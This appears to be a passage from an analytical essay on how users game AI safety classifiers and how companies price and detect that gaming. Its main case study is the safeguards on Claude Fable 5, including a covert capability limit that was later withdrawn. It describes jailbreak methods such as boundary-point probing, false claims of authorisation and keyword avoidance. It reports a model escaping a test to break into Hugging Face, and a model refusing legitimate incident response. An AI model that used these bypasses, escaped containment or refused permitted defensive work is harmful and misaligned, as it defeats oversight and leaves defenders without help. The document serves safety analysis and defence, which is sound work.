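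Researchers have tested several ways to detect probing, though mostly in settings other than a graded gate. The earliest work concerned image classifiers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) describes methods that flag an account for sending many similar images, or many that lie close to the boundary between two labels. Checking for similarity can flag innocent users, such as someone sending stills from a security camera, and checking for closeness to the boundary may not flag an attacker until he is about to succeed.

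*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a defense for language models that tracks how the queries in a session relate to each other. It is designed to stop attackers from extracting a company's hidden instructions to its model. Early in a session, the defense can only assess queries individually. After enough queries, it checks for suspicious patterns across them and can block the rest of the session.

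*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* includes a defence that works across sessions. It scores every prompt a user sends, keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious from histories of 10 to 400 prompts, and uses a classifier to judge them together. Harmless prompts don't displace suspicious ones, so an attacker can't flush the record by sending many of them, as they could if it held only the latest queries. In the benchmark, looking at the history improved detection over judging prompts one at a time.

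Honest users who reword a request after a mistaken refusal can look a lot like attackers. Both send similar requests, probably close to the threshold, and change a few words each time. Suppose 10,000 users do this in a week, 100 of them attackers, and a detector flags 90% of the attackers and 5% of the rest. It flags 90 attackers and 495 honest users. If the company blocks every flagged account, most of the people it locks out will be honest users whom the estimator had already misjudged. A milder response, such as asking for identification, would burden them less.

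Attackers can still split their requests between accounts, so the protection depends on how much it costs them to open another one.

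## What does it cost to fool an AI safeguard, and can identity checks raise the price?

The worked examples assume that lowering a risk score by one point takes 0.2 units of effort. Tests of real AI safeguards usually record how long a skilled tester needs to find a jailbreak that completely defeats the safeguard, or how often an automated attacker succeeds. These results are enough to show whether a binary gate is hard to beat, but a designer setting the slope of a ramp also needs to know how much effort each one-point reduction takes, which the tests don't measure.

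### Hours and attempts

Most testers look for a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute had found one in every system it had tested by December 2025, when it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the older system, using an already public weakness. Breaking the newer one took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

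The effort needed to fool a safeguard also depends on the topic. According to *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk by the institute's Xander Davies, testers needed five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and the institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into defence.

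The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute needed six hours to find a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its later Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who drew jailbreaks from that set at random would need about 12 attempts on average to fool Astra, compared with two or three for Sol.

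Anthropic published stronger results for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. One outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message cyber requests. In a 400-turn automated test like the one for Opus 5, Fable 5 resisted attacks better than the company's earlier public models. The tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic had seen no jailbreak succeed on more complex, realistic ones. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

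A thousand hours of testing without a universal jailbreak gives only a lower bound on the average time needed to find one. If testers found them at an average rate of one per 333 hours, there would be only a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. The average is therefore probably at least 330 hours of this kind of work. But a typical bounty hunter may achieve much less in an hour than the institute's experts.

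Searching for a jailbreak is also a different kind of cost from c. In the theory, users pay for every disguise, whereas someone who has found a universal jailbreak can reuse it. Suppose the search costs F, each use costs a further k, each answer is worth v, and the jailbreak works N times before the company blocks it. The search is worthwhile if

N × (v − k) > F.

At $100 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $700. If k is negligible and the jailbreak works 1,000 times, the attacker breaks even by gaining 70 cents from each answer. If the company blocks the jailbreak after two uses, he needs $350 from each. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to develop that it can stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Fast detection helps much less against an attacker who needs only one answer and is willing to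 pay $700 for it.

### Does a disguise spoil the answer?

A jailbreak can also cost the attacker some of the answer's quality. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this with maths and biology questions that have known answers, because it is hard to check whether instructions for a bomb are any good. They made models refuse these harmless questions, jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

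tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The second accuracy counts only questions that the jailbroken model tried to answer. A model that falls from 90% to 60% correct has a tax of one third. Across eight kinds of jailbreak, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, even among attacks about equally good at preventing refusals. Larger models didn't have a lower tax.

More recent models keep most of their capabilities when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Experienced testers had developed most of these jailbreaks against real safeguards. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. Weaker models often couldn't understand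 heavily disguised questions.

The strongest attack, which was automated, got past Anthropic's biology classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Versions that fooled the classifier more thoroughly didn't produce worse answers. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic conclude that companies shouldn't count on this loss of accuracy, called the jailbreak tax, when they argue that a model is safe.

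The tax may still matter for longer tasks. It averaged 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, the tax averaged 40% across a selection of the jailbreaks.

In an earlier example, each point of disguise removed a fifth of the answer's value, which reduced the most disguise worthwhile for one attacker from 50 points to about 4.5. A total loss of 2% would barely lower that limit, since an answer worth 10 would still be worth 9.8.

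A large jailbreak tax does more to discourage gaming if the gate falls back to a weaker model instead of refusing. Suppose the weaker model gives an attacker 0.48 of the full model's help, as Opus 4.8 did relative to Opus 5 in one of Anthropic's tests. If a disguise lowers the quality of the full model's answer by 40%, the attacker gets 0.6, which is only 0.12 more than the fallback would give him but 0.6 more than a refusal would. With a tax of 2%, he gains 0.50 over the fallback and 0.98 over a refusal. In this example, the fallback removes about half the gain from a jailbreak with a 2% tax and most of the gain from one with a 40% tax, but it also gives the attacker 0.48 for no effort.

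### Attackers who just claimed permission

Many real attackers don't need a sophisticated jailbreak. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published on 4 August 2026 by Cisco's security research arm, Talos, analyses logs that hackers' AI tools had left on computers. Most of the time, users simply said they were allowed to do what they were asking about, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated disguises in the logs.

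One user asked for a tool to flood a network with traffic, claiming to be testing a home network's defences. The model built it after the user answered a question about the target. It objected more strongly once later messages suggested that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but by then the user had a basic version. The model warned another user, who was sending mass email, that the messages would mislead people who had never joined the user's site. When the user claimed that the recipients were former members, the model dropped its objection and made up an explanation for evidence that they weren't.

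Claims didn't always work. Some models prompted users for written authorisation or a link to a programme in which the target invited outside testing. One user argued with a model for a long time, then switched to one without safeguards and got the work done.

Talos doesn't say what share of claims succeeded, and it could only study people careless enough to leave logs. Its findings are compatible with the results for Fable 5 because Anthropic's testers were trying to beat unusually strict safeguards, while the people in the logs used a range of products and often wanted ordinary dual-use help. The UK AI Security Institute found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

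### Why a free claim stops being informative

Suppose 900 of 1,000 users own the code they ask about and the other 100 are attackers. At first, 60% of the owners mention that they own it, and 10% of the attackers falsely claim to own it. That makes 540 true claims and 10 false ones, so 98% of the claims are true. A gate trained on this data will give more help to people who make the claim.

The other 90 attackers now have a reason to add the sentence, which takes no effort. If they all do, 540 claims are true and 100 are false, so only 84% of the users making the claim are owners, compared with 90% of all users. The company would then do better to treat the claim as a warning sign. But if it did, attackers would stop making the claim, and it would become reliable again.

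This can reach equilibrium only when making the claim doesn't change how much help a user gets. If the gate gives more help to groups with more owners, the same share of owners and attackers must then make the claim, so it carries no information about which of the two a user is. In this example that share is 60%, and owners are 90% of both the people who make the claim and those who don't.

For a claim to stay informative, an attacker must lose more by lying than the answer is worth to him, while an honest user must lose less than the answer is worth by telling the truth. A signed statement can meet this condition if the company knows who signed it and can penalise a lie. An attacker can also lose something if his claim gets him a less useful answer, such as a patch instead of an exploit. Asking for written authorisation, as some models in Talos's logs did, makes lying harder only if somebody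 can check the document.

### When the designer gets the cost wrong

A designer who uses a costly signal still needs to know what it costs. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) study a designer who must commit to a single classifier without knowing how much effort users need to change their inputs. They prove that even a small error in estimating that effort can ruin the classifier.

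Their theorem says that for any two different sets of costs, and any ε from 0 to one half, there is a population of users for which a perfect classifier exists under each set. But a designer who assumes the first set when the second is true gets a share ε of verdicts wrong, and one who makes the opposite mistake gets 1 − ε wrong. When ε is one half, either mistake makes the classifier no better than a coin toss.

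This can happen in a variant of the worked example where every harmless request has a natural score of 7.0 and every harmful one 7.1. If users have a reach of 5, a threshold of 2.05 admits every honest user and blocks every attacker, because honest users need to lower their scores by 4.95 points and attackers by 5.05. If gaming takes 2% less effort than the designer thought, the reach is 5.1 and every attacker gets through. If it takes 2% more, the reach is 4.9 and the gate blocks every harmless request.

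Real requests are more spread out, so a 2% mistake would usually affect only a few of them. But a company's uncertainty about the cost of gaming is likely to be far greater than 2%, given that the institute's two systems differed in cost by a factor of 40.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend choosing a range of plausible costs and minimising error under the worst of them. Their method penalises rules that rely on features users can easily change, which is similar to Frankel and Kartik's advice.

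This caution can make the gate refuse more harmless requests from honest users. In the original worked example, if the designer knew that the reach was 4, a threshold of 3 would stop every attacker. If she knows only that the reach is between 4 and 6, she needs a threshold of 1. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 1 raises the share of harmless requests refused from 57% to 86% for honest users who don't game the score.

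An AI company can usually correct a mistake by updating its gate. The one-shot result matters most when a single bad period would do too much damage, as it might if the AI helped someone make a biological weapon.

### Scoring jailbreaks

People may disagree about how much a jailbreak matters. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, but Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

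Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four criteria for judging a jailbreak's severity, which the company is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In a later draft, the company turns them into a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The criteria roughly match the four quantities in the formula for when a search is worthwhile.

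| Criterion | What gives a high score | Closest quantity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | The answers go far beyond what existing tools offer | High v, the value of each answer |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many tasks or targets | High N, the number of uses |
| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who knows the technique can easily turn it into an attack | Low k, the cost of each use |
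| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Low F, the cost of the search |

The last two criteria measure how much skill it takes to get past an AI model's safeguards, not how much skill it takes to hack. The jailbreak tax comes under capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick a few good answers out of many bad ones still needs their own expertise.

Under the draft, the sum of the four scores sets a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is always CJS-0. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

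Adding up the scores could understate some risks. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find gets 0 for discoverability, so its total can be low even if one well-funded group has already found it. Reviewers can raise the level in such a case, but this relies on the kind of judgement that the scale is meant to make more consistent. The discoverability score can also jump from 0 to the maximum overnight if someone leaks a technique that a trusted tester had kept confidential.

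### Wording, purpose, history and identity

A gate can use information besides the wording of a request. The table compares four kinds by what an attacker needs to fake them and what they require of honest users.

| Information | What it takes to fake | Burden on honest users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | Seconds for a simple change, up to hundreds of hours for a universal jailbreak | They may have to reword each request that sounds dangerous |
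| Stated purpose | One sentence | One sentence, if they know that it matters |
| Account history | A period of harmless use, or somebody else's account | Newcomers have no record to rely on |
| Verified identity | False documents, a willing accomplice or a stolen account | Loss of privacy, paperwork and waiting, and some can't qualify |

OpenAI trained the Astra model itself to refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk, so the same request can get different answers for different users.

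A bad record deters an attacker only if opening a new account is expensive. Suppose a new account gets 0.6 access, where 1 is a full answer, and a flagged account gets 0.2. The attacker will open a new account whenever doing so costs less than 0.4 of the value of a full answer. The company could remove this incentive by giving new accounts only 0.2 as well, but honest newcomers would then get less help.

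Identity checks make accounts harder to replace. In the example with a limit of 10 attempts per account, each attempt had a 1% chance of success, so an attacker would need about 10.5 accounts on average. At $2 per account, that costs about $21. If each account needs a new verified identity that costs $500 to fake or steal, the total is more than $5,200. An honest user verifies only once and can spread that effort over all later requests.

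### Who gets verified access?

Anthropic gives a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without the cyber safeguards. It provides this access through Project Glasswing, which it runs with the US government. At the June launch, Anthropic also planned a programme that other security organisations could apply to. It expects to keep blocking high-risk dual-use work on Fable 5, such as writing exploits, until it can better limit access to people it knows it can trust.

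The life-science programme that Anthropic announced at the same time gives a small number of researchers from a range of organisations access to Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards. The cyber safeguards stay on, so a hacker would gain little by stealing a biologist's account. Anthropic's announcement describes who the programmes are for but not how it checks applicants.

OpenAI's programme is open to individuals as well as organisations. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. The company later added higher tiers for people who do more to prove that they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and offers two kinds of access, Blue and Red.

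OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18 and to set up stronger account security. It considers who they are, what they plan to do, the risk, and how much they could contribute to cybersecurity more widely. Organisations describe their security capabilities and the defensive work they want to support. OpenAI may verify a large company as a whole instead of checking each employee. Users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test.

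Approved users get models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers before extending them to Daybreak Blue users. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes the company as saying it also uses monitoring, restrictions on approved uses and legal attestations. Users can still sign a false attestation, but doing so is riskier when OpenAI knows who they are.

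### The safety penalty

Some defenders think the safeguards still slow them down too much. Bianco's (2026) article for Cisco Talos, *The safety penalty*, is named for the time security teams lose when a model refuses legitimate work. Its main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate, but the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with fewer restrictions, delayed the company's response.

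Verified access could prevent such refusals, but probably only for teams that arranged it before they needed it. OpenAI reviews every application and doesn't approve all of them. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready. Another Talos article, *Sorry, I can't help with that*, argues that organisations should be able to choose their own guardrails. That would suit established security teams, but the AI company would depend heavily on verifying the right organisations.

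Bianco also says that safeguards don't hinder attackers, because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Talos's logs only partly support this. Some attackers spent a lot of time arguing with models, although switching models solved the problem for one of them. How much the gate achieves depends on how far the protected model is ahead of the unrestricted ones. If the gap is small, the gate denies attackers little but still hinders defenders. Attackers have more reason to game the gate, or to take over an account that has already passed the checks, when the gap is large.

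### Stolen and borrowed accounts

Attackers have already used a stolen AI account. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes how they broke into a software developer's server in February 2026 and copied his installation of Claude, including session logs from months of harmless work. A safeguard that relaxed its checks for accounts with a long, clean record could have relaxed them for the attackers too.

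OpenAI's required account security should make logins harder to steal, but it may not help when an attacker controls a computer where the user is already logged in. Verification also gives attackers more reason to steal an account. If an unverified user gets 0.2 access and a verified one gets 1, a thief who takes over a verified account gains 0.8 of the value of a full answer on each request sent before someone notices.

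Access can also pass to other people with the AI company's permission. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has begun to let some firms build its security models into products and services for their own clients. OpenAI can verify these firms, but it relies at least partly on them to know who their clients are.

An identity check may also not cover the relevant fact. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Even an accurate check doesn't establish what a person intends. A verified security professional can still attack a former employer or lend a colleague his account. Monitoring might catch such misuse if the requests don't fit the work OpenAI approved him for, but many of an attacker's requests will look like ordinary security testing.

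## What happened when Claude Fable 5 sent risky requests to a weaker model?

Most people who used Claude Fable 5 in 2026 had no verified access, so how much help they got depended on the gate. Anthropic released the model on 9 June and changed the gate several times over the next five months, usually explaining why.

At launch, the gate's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. If a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the app notified the user. Anthropic argued that this was a far better experience than a refusal. It had tuned the classifiers cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests, but on average they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

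The average combines users with very different fallback rates. Someone who wrote marketing copy might never see a fallback, while a biologist could expect one on most questions. This was because Anthropic had chosen to block nearly all of biology until it had a narrower classifier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch, but got a normal answer by the time the article came out.

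The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the trade-off in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that Anthropic was never going to release the model without safeguards, so the alternative was using Opus 4.8 for every request instead of 5% of them. Even the biologist was no worse off than before the launch, though she gained much less from it than other users.

### A yes-or-no decision with a partial penalty

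The classifiers made a yes-or-no decision about whether a request went to Fable 5, but the consequence was graded because a flagged user still got whatever help Opus 4.8 could provide.

That share varied widely between tasks. Anthropic's system card compares Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards. In the table, access is Opus 4.8's result divided by Mythos 5's. The last column applies this ratio to the worked example, where users have a reach of 5 points if the gate leaves them with no help. With a fallback, a disguise gains them only the help that Opus 4.8 couldn't have given, so their reach shrinks to 5 × (1 − access).

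| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Access after fallback | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a working exploit for Firefox | 88.4% of attempts | 8.8% of attempts | 0.10 | 4.5 |
| Exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine (average milestones reached, out of 16) | 10.75 | 5.56 | 0.52 | 2.4 |
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% of flaws | 78.1% of flaws | 0.93 | 0.3 |

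A user who wanted a Firefox exploit therefore had almost as much reason to disguise the request as if the weaker model had given no help, while a user who wanted to reproduce a known flaw had almost no reason to disguise it.

A refusal might have had nearly the same effect, though. Opus 4.8 was already available to the public, so anyone Fable 5 refused could have asked the older model instead. For the same reason, the fallback gave attackers little they didn't already have. Its main benefit was to save honest users a step. A fallback would change users' incentives more if they had no other way to reach the weaker model.

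Anthropic used the same classifiers for developers who built their own products on Fable 5, but handled flagged requests differently. By default, its programming interface blocked the request and returned a reason with a category. Developers could write their own fallback or turn on Anthropic's.

The gate also responded to how a conversation developed. In tests where nobody tried to evade it, it flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit Chrome's engine, after an average of 27 turns. 10a Labs, an outside firm, found that the classifiers reacted to risky words and also to the overall pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared. Rewording a single message is therefore less useful against such a gate, but an honest developer can be switched to the weaker model halfway through a job.

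### The safety margin

Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin catches harmful requests that the classifiers score too low. Anthropic says it also helps against jailbreaks, because many of them work only on a narrow set of requests near the boundary, which are unlikely to do harm.

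The worked example has a safety margin too. Harmful requests start at a score of 7, so a threshold of 2 leaves a margin of 5 points. A disguise that lowers the score by 3 points can get a request with a natural score of 5 through the gate, but that request was harmless. In this example, Anthropic's "minor jailbreak" is a disguise that lowers the score by less than the margin. The drawback of the margin is the social burden that Milli and colleagues describe.

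A margin can't stop an attacker who can lower the risk score by more than the margin. Anthropic expected its cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack in a row, though not to complete long tasks reliably. The margin probably stopped most casual attackers, but experts could still get past it.

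### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic's launch announcement left out a fourth safeguard. According to page 13 of the 319-page system card, Fable 5 would also give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train the largest language models or designing chips for them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself rather than pass them to another model. Anthropic would limit its effectiveness without telling the user, by changing the prompt, steering the model's activations or making small adjustments to its weights.

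Anthropic has since replaced this passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be worse than its own. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but people could ignore the ban.

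The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes critics including a former White House adviser and a former Anthropic employee. Some objected to any limit on AI research because they thought it would help Anthropic stay ahead of everyone else. Others objected to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, on Interconnects, that the visible filters were frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and that the hidden safeguard was the damaging part.

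*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) explains how secrecy could hurt people who never triggered the safeguard. Users can report a mistaken flag only if they see it, so Anthropic would lose the complaints that had helped it correct earlier classifiers. Outsiders might not notice if the safeguard's scope grew. AI safety researchers often do work that resembles frontier development. Many couldn't tell whether they were affected, so they hesitated to use the model at all. Mowshowitz argued that a visible fallback would cause less disruption even if it triggered ten times as often.

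Late on 10 June, the day after launch, Anthropic reversed the policy, telling Fortune that it had made the wrong trade-off and apologising. From then on, flagged requests about frontier development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like other flagged requests. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes most of the company's explanation. Anthropic said that it needs time to make a visible safeguard robust because people can probe it, but that it can target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. In the rest of the statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests until the classifiers improved.

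The theory supports this reasoning, because feedback makes a suitable disguise easier to find. Suppose a visible notice cuts the effort per point by a sixth in the worked example. The reach then grows from 5 to 6, so the threshold has to fall from 2 to 1. The share of honest users' harmless requests that are blocked rises from 71% to 86%.

Some attacks depend on this feedback. Boundary-point jailbreaking, for example, repeatedly changes a prompt according to whether the classifier flagged the last version. Before launch, the firm Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying this method on safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. It got some answers to single questions but found no universal jailbreak.

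Secrecy would probably also have lasted longer for AI development than for hacking, because an ordinary mistake could also make a training system slightly inefficient. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and the work was so good that he wouldn't have noticed if he hadn't been told. The hidden safeguard might have worked because it was hard to detect, which is also why people found it so alarming.

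It isn't clear how many more harmless requests the visible version flags. The revised system card drops the 0.03% estimate and says only that the classifiers shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

Anecdotal evidence suggests that some users tried to get around the classifiers. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher who said Fable 5 would help with his work as long as he kept adding "for safety reasons" and never wrote "improve", and another who had removed every mention of adversaries. Mowshowitz suspects that they were mostly joking or guessing. If the tricks did work, people with harmless aims were gaming the classifiers, and an attacker could have used the same tricks.

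### The Amazon report and the retrained classifier

On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. Users lost access that night and didn't get Fable 5 back until 1 July.

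The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had breached only the safety margin.

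If that is right, an attacker had no reason to use the technique for these tasks, because the fallback would have given the same help. But this is a company's assessment of a flaw in its own product, and the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so the technique might have been more useful against harder targets.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

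The company retrained the classifier in response to gaming, although the example came from researchers rather than the company's own traffic. The 99% figure applies to the specific technique Amazon reported. It doesn't show how well the classifier works against someone who knows about the change and modifies the technique, which is the next step in the process Perdomo and colleagues describe.

The new classifier probably helped to end a suspension during which nobody could use Fable 5. The harm it prevented would not seem to justify it alone, because honest programmers lost some of Fable 5's help so that Anthropic could block something weaker models would do anyway. In the theory, a designer weighs harmful answers against mistaken refusals. Anthropic also had to consider how a government would react to even a minor bypass, which is a reason to choose a wider margin than the harm alone would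 justify.

### Narrowing the biology gate

On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced the next big change, an update that had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, discuss symptoms or explain biology for a course, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical work.

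A designer can reduce mistaken flags by raising the threshold, but this also lets more harmful requests through. Improving the estimator can reduce them without doing so. Anthropic did both. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. The retrained classifier was better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones, so Anthropic could allow many requests that had been in the safety margin.

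The improved estimator fits Couto and colleagues' finding that better detection helps honest people more than faster adaptation does. However, Anthropic needed about two months to narrow the biology gate, and says that waiting for a better classifier before launch would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

A narrower gate may still be easier to game. At launch, someone who wanted help with a dangerous virus had to make the request look unrelated to biology. After the update, making it look like a question from a patient or a student might be enough. Suppose the threshold rose from 1 to 4 in the worked example. An attacker whose request has a natural score of 8 used to need a disguise worth 7 points, more than his reach of 5. Now he needs only 4, so he has a reason to try.

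This could be offset if the new classifier is harder to fool per point, or if an answer written for a patient is of little use to someone making a weapon. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Its announcement gives no success rate for disguised requests, even though Anthropic warns there that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

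The update did much less for professional biologists. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The remaining restrictions therefore fell on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Their fallback did improve, because the newer Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 for these requests. A stronger fallback gives more capability to everyone whose requests are flagged, including attackers, but it also means attackers gain less by disguising their requests.

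### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, which is probably the August improvement rather than a further cut.

The larger change was in cybersecurity. On software vendor Waxell's blog, Logan Kelly quotes Anthropic as telling users of its coding tool to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of that drop may have reversed the increase in flags on routine coding that came with the retrained classifier. Fable 5.1 could also identify software vulnerabilities for any user, but not write exploits, so a programmer who asked it to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could get the full model's answer.

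In June, a technique that got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities led the US government to impose export controls on the model. Less than three months later, Anthropic allowed the same kind of request, so users no longer needed a technique. In terms of the theory, Anthropic changed which requests belong behind the gate, which helps honest users more than a small shift in the threshold would. The change also removes any reason to game the score for that task.

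Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 says that the company widened the safety margin because the model was better at hacking, but that the safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Both can be true because the card counts a blocked request as a false positive only if the classifier isn't intended to block it, and Anthropic intends to block harmless requests inside the margin. The company's August announcement had called such requests false positives. Under the narrower definition, a fall in false positives doesn't show that the gate blocks fewer harmless requests. The drop in interventions is better evidence because it includes every time the gate acted.

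Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and kept strong cyber and biology safeguards on it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that need more access to the company's expanded verification programmes. Anthropic has made its safeguards less strict for everyday questions, but relies on identity checks for professionals whose requests it can't tell from an attacker's.

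### How many users gamed the gate?

Anthropic's figures show how often the classifiers triggered, but not how often users disguised a request or how many flagged requests were harmless. This also makes a drop in fallbacks hard to interpret. Anthropic may have improved the classifier, users may have learned which words to avoid, or biologists may have gone elsewhere.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic has run since June. After each response, the model gets a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety, and it gives the conversation a priority for human review. The researchers report that this has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

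On Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Even a 1% error rate makes the flags a poor count of attackers. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, the check would flag 780 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Its accuracy is also measured against another classifier, so the figures leave out any disguised requests that both missed. Some users may also have asked openly for something harmful and got an answer because the estimator made an error, so not every harmful conversation involves gaming.

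Anthropic probably has the data for a better estimate. Since the launch of Fable 5, it has kept all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks and reduce false positives. It could check what users do after a fallback and how often they reword the request until Fable 5 answers. Reviewers would still have to work out whether each user was clarifying an honest request or disguising a harmful one.

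The record also doesn't show whether the fallback led to less gaming than a refusal would have. The same classifiers triggered a fallback in Anthropic's apps and a block in its programming interface, but a simple comparison of the two would mislead because developers can automate their attempts and may want different things from people who use a chatbot. A fairer test would randomly assign harmless-looking flagged requests to a fallback or a refusal, then compare how often users reworded them. The difference might still be small as long as anyone who is refused can open the weaker model themselves.
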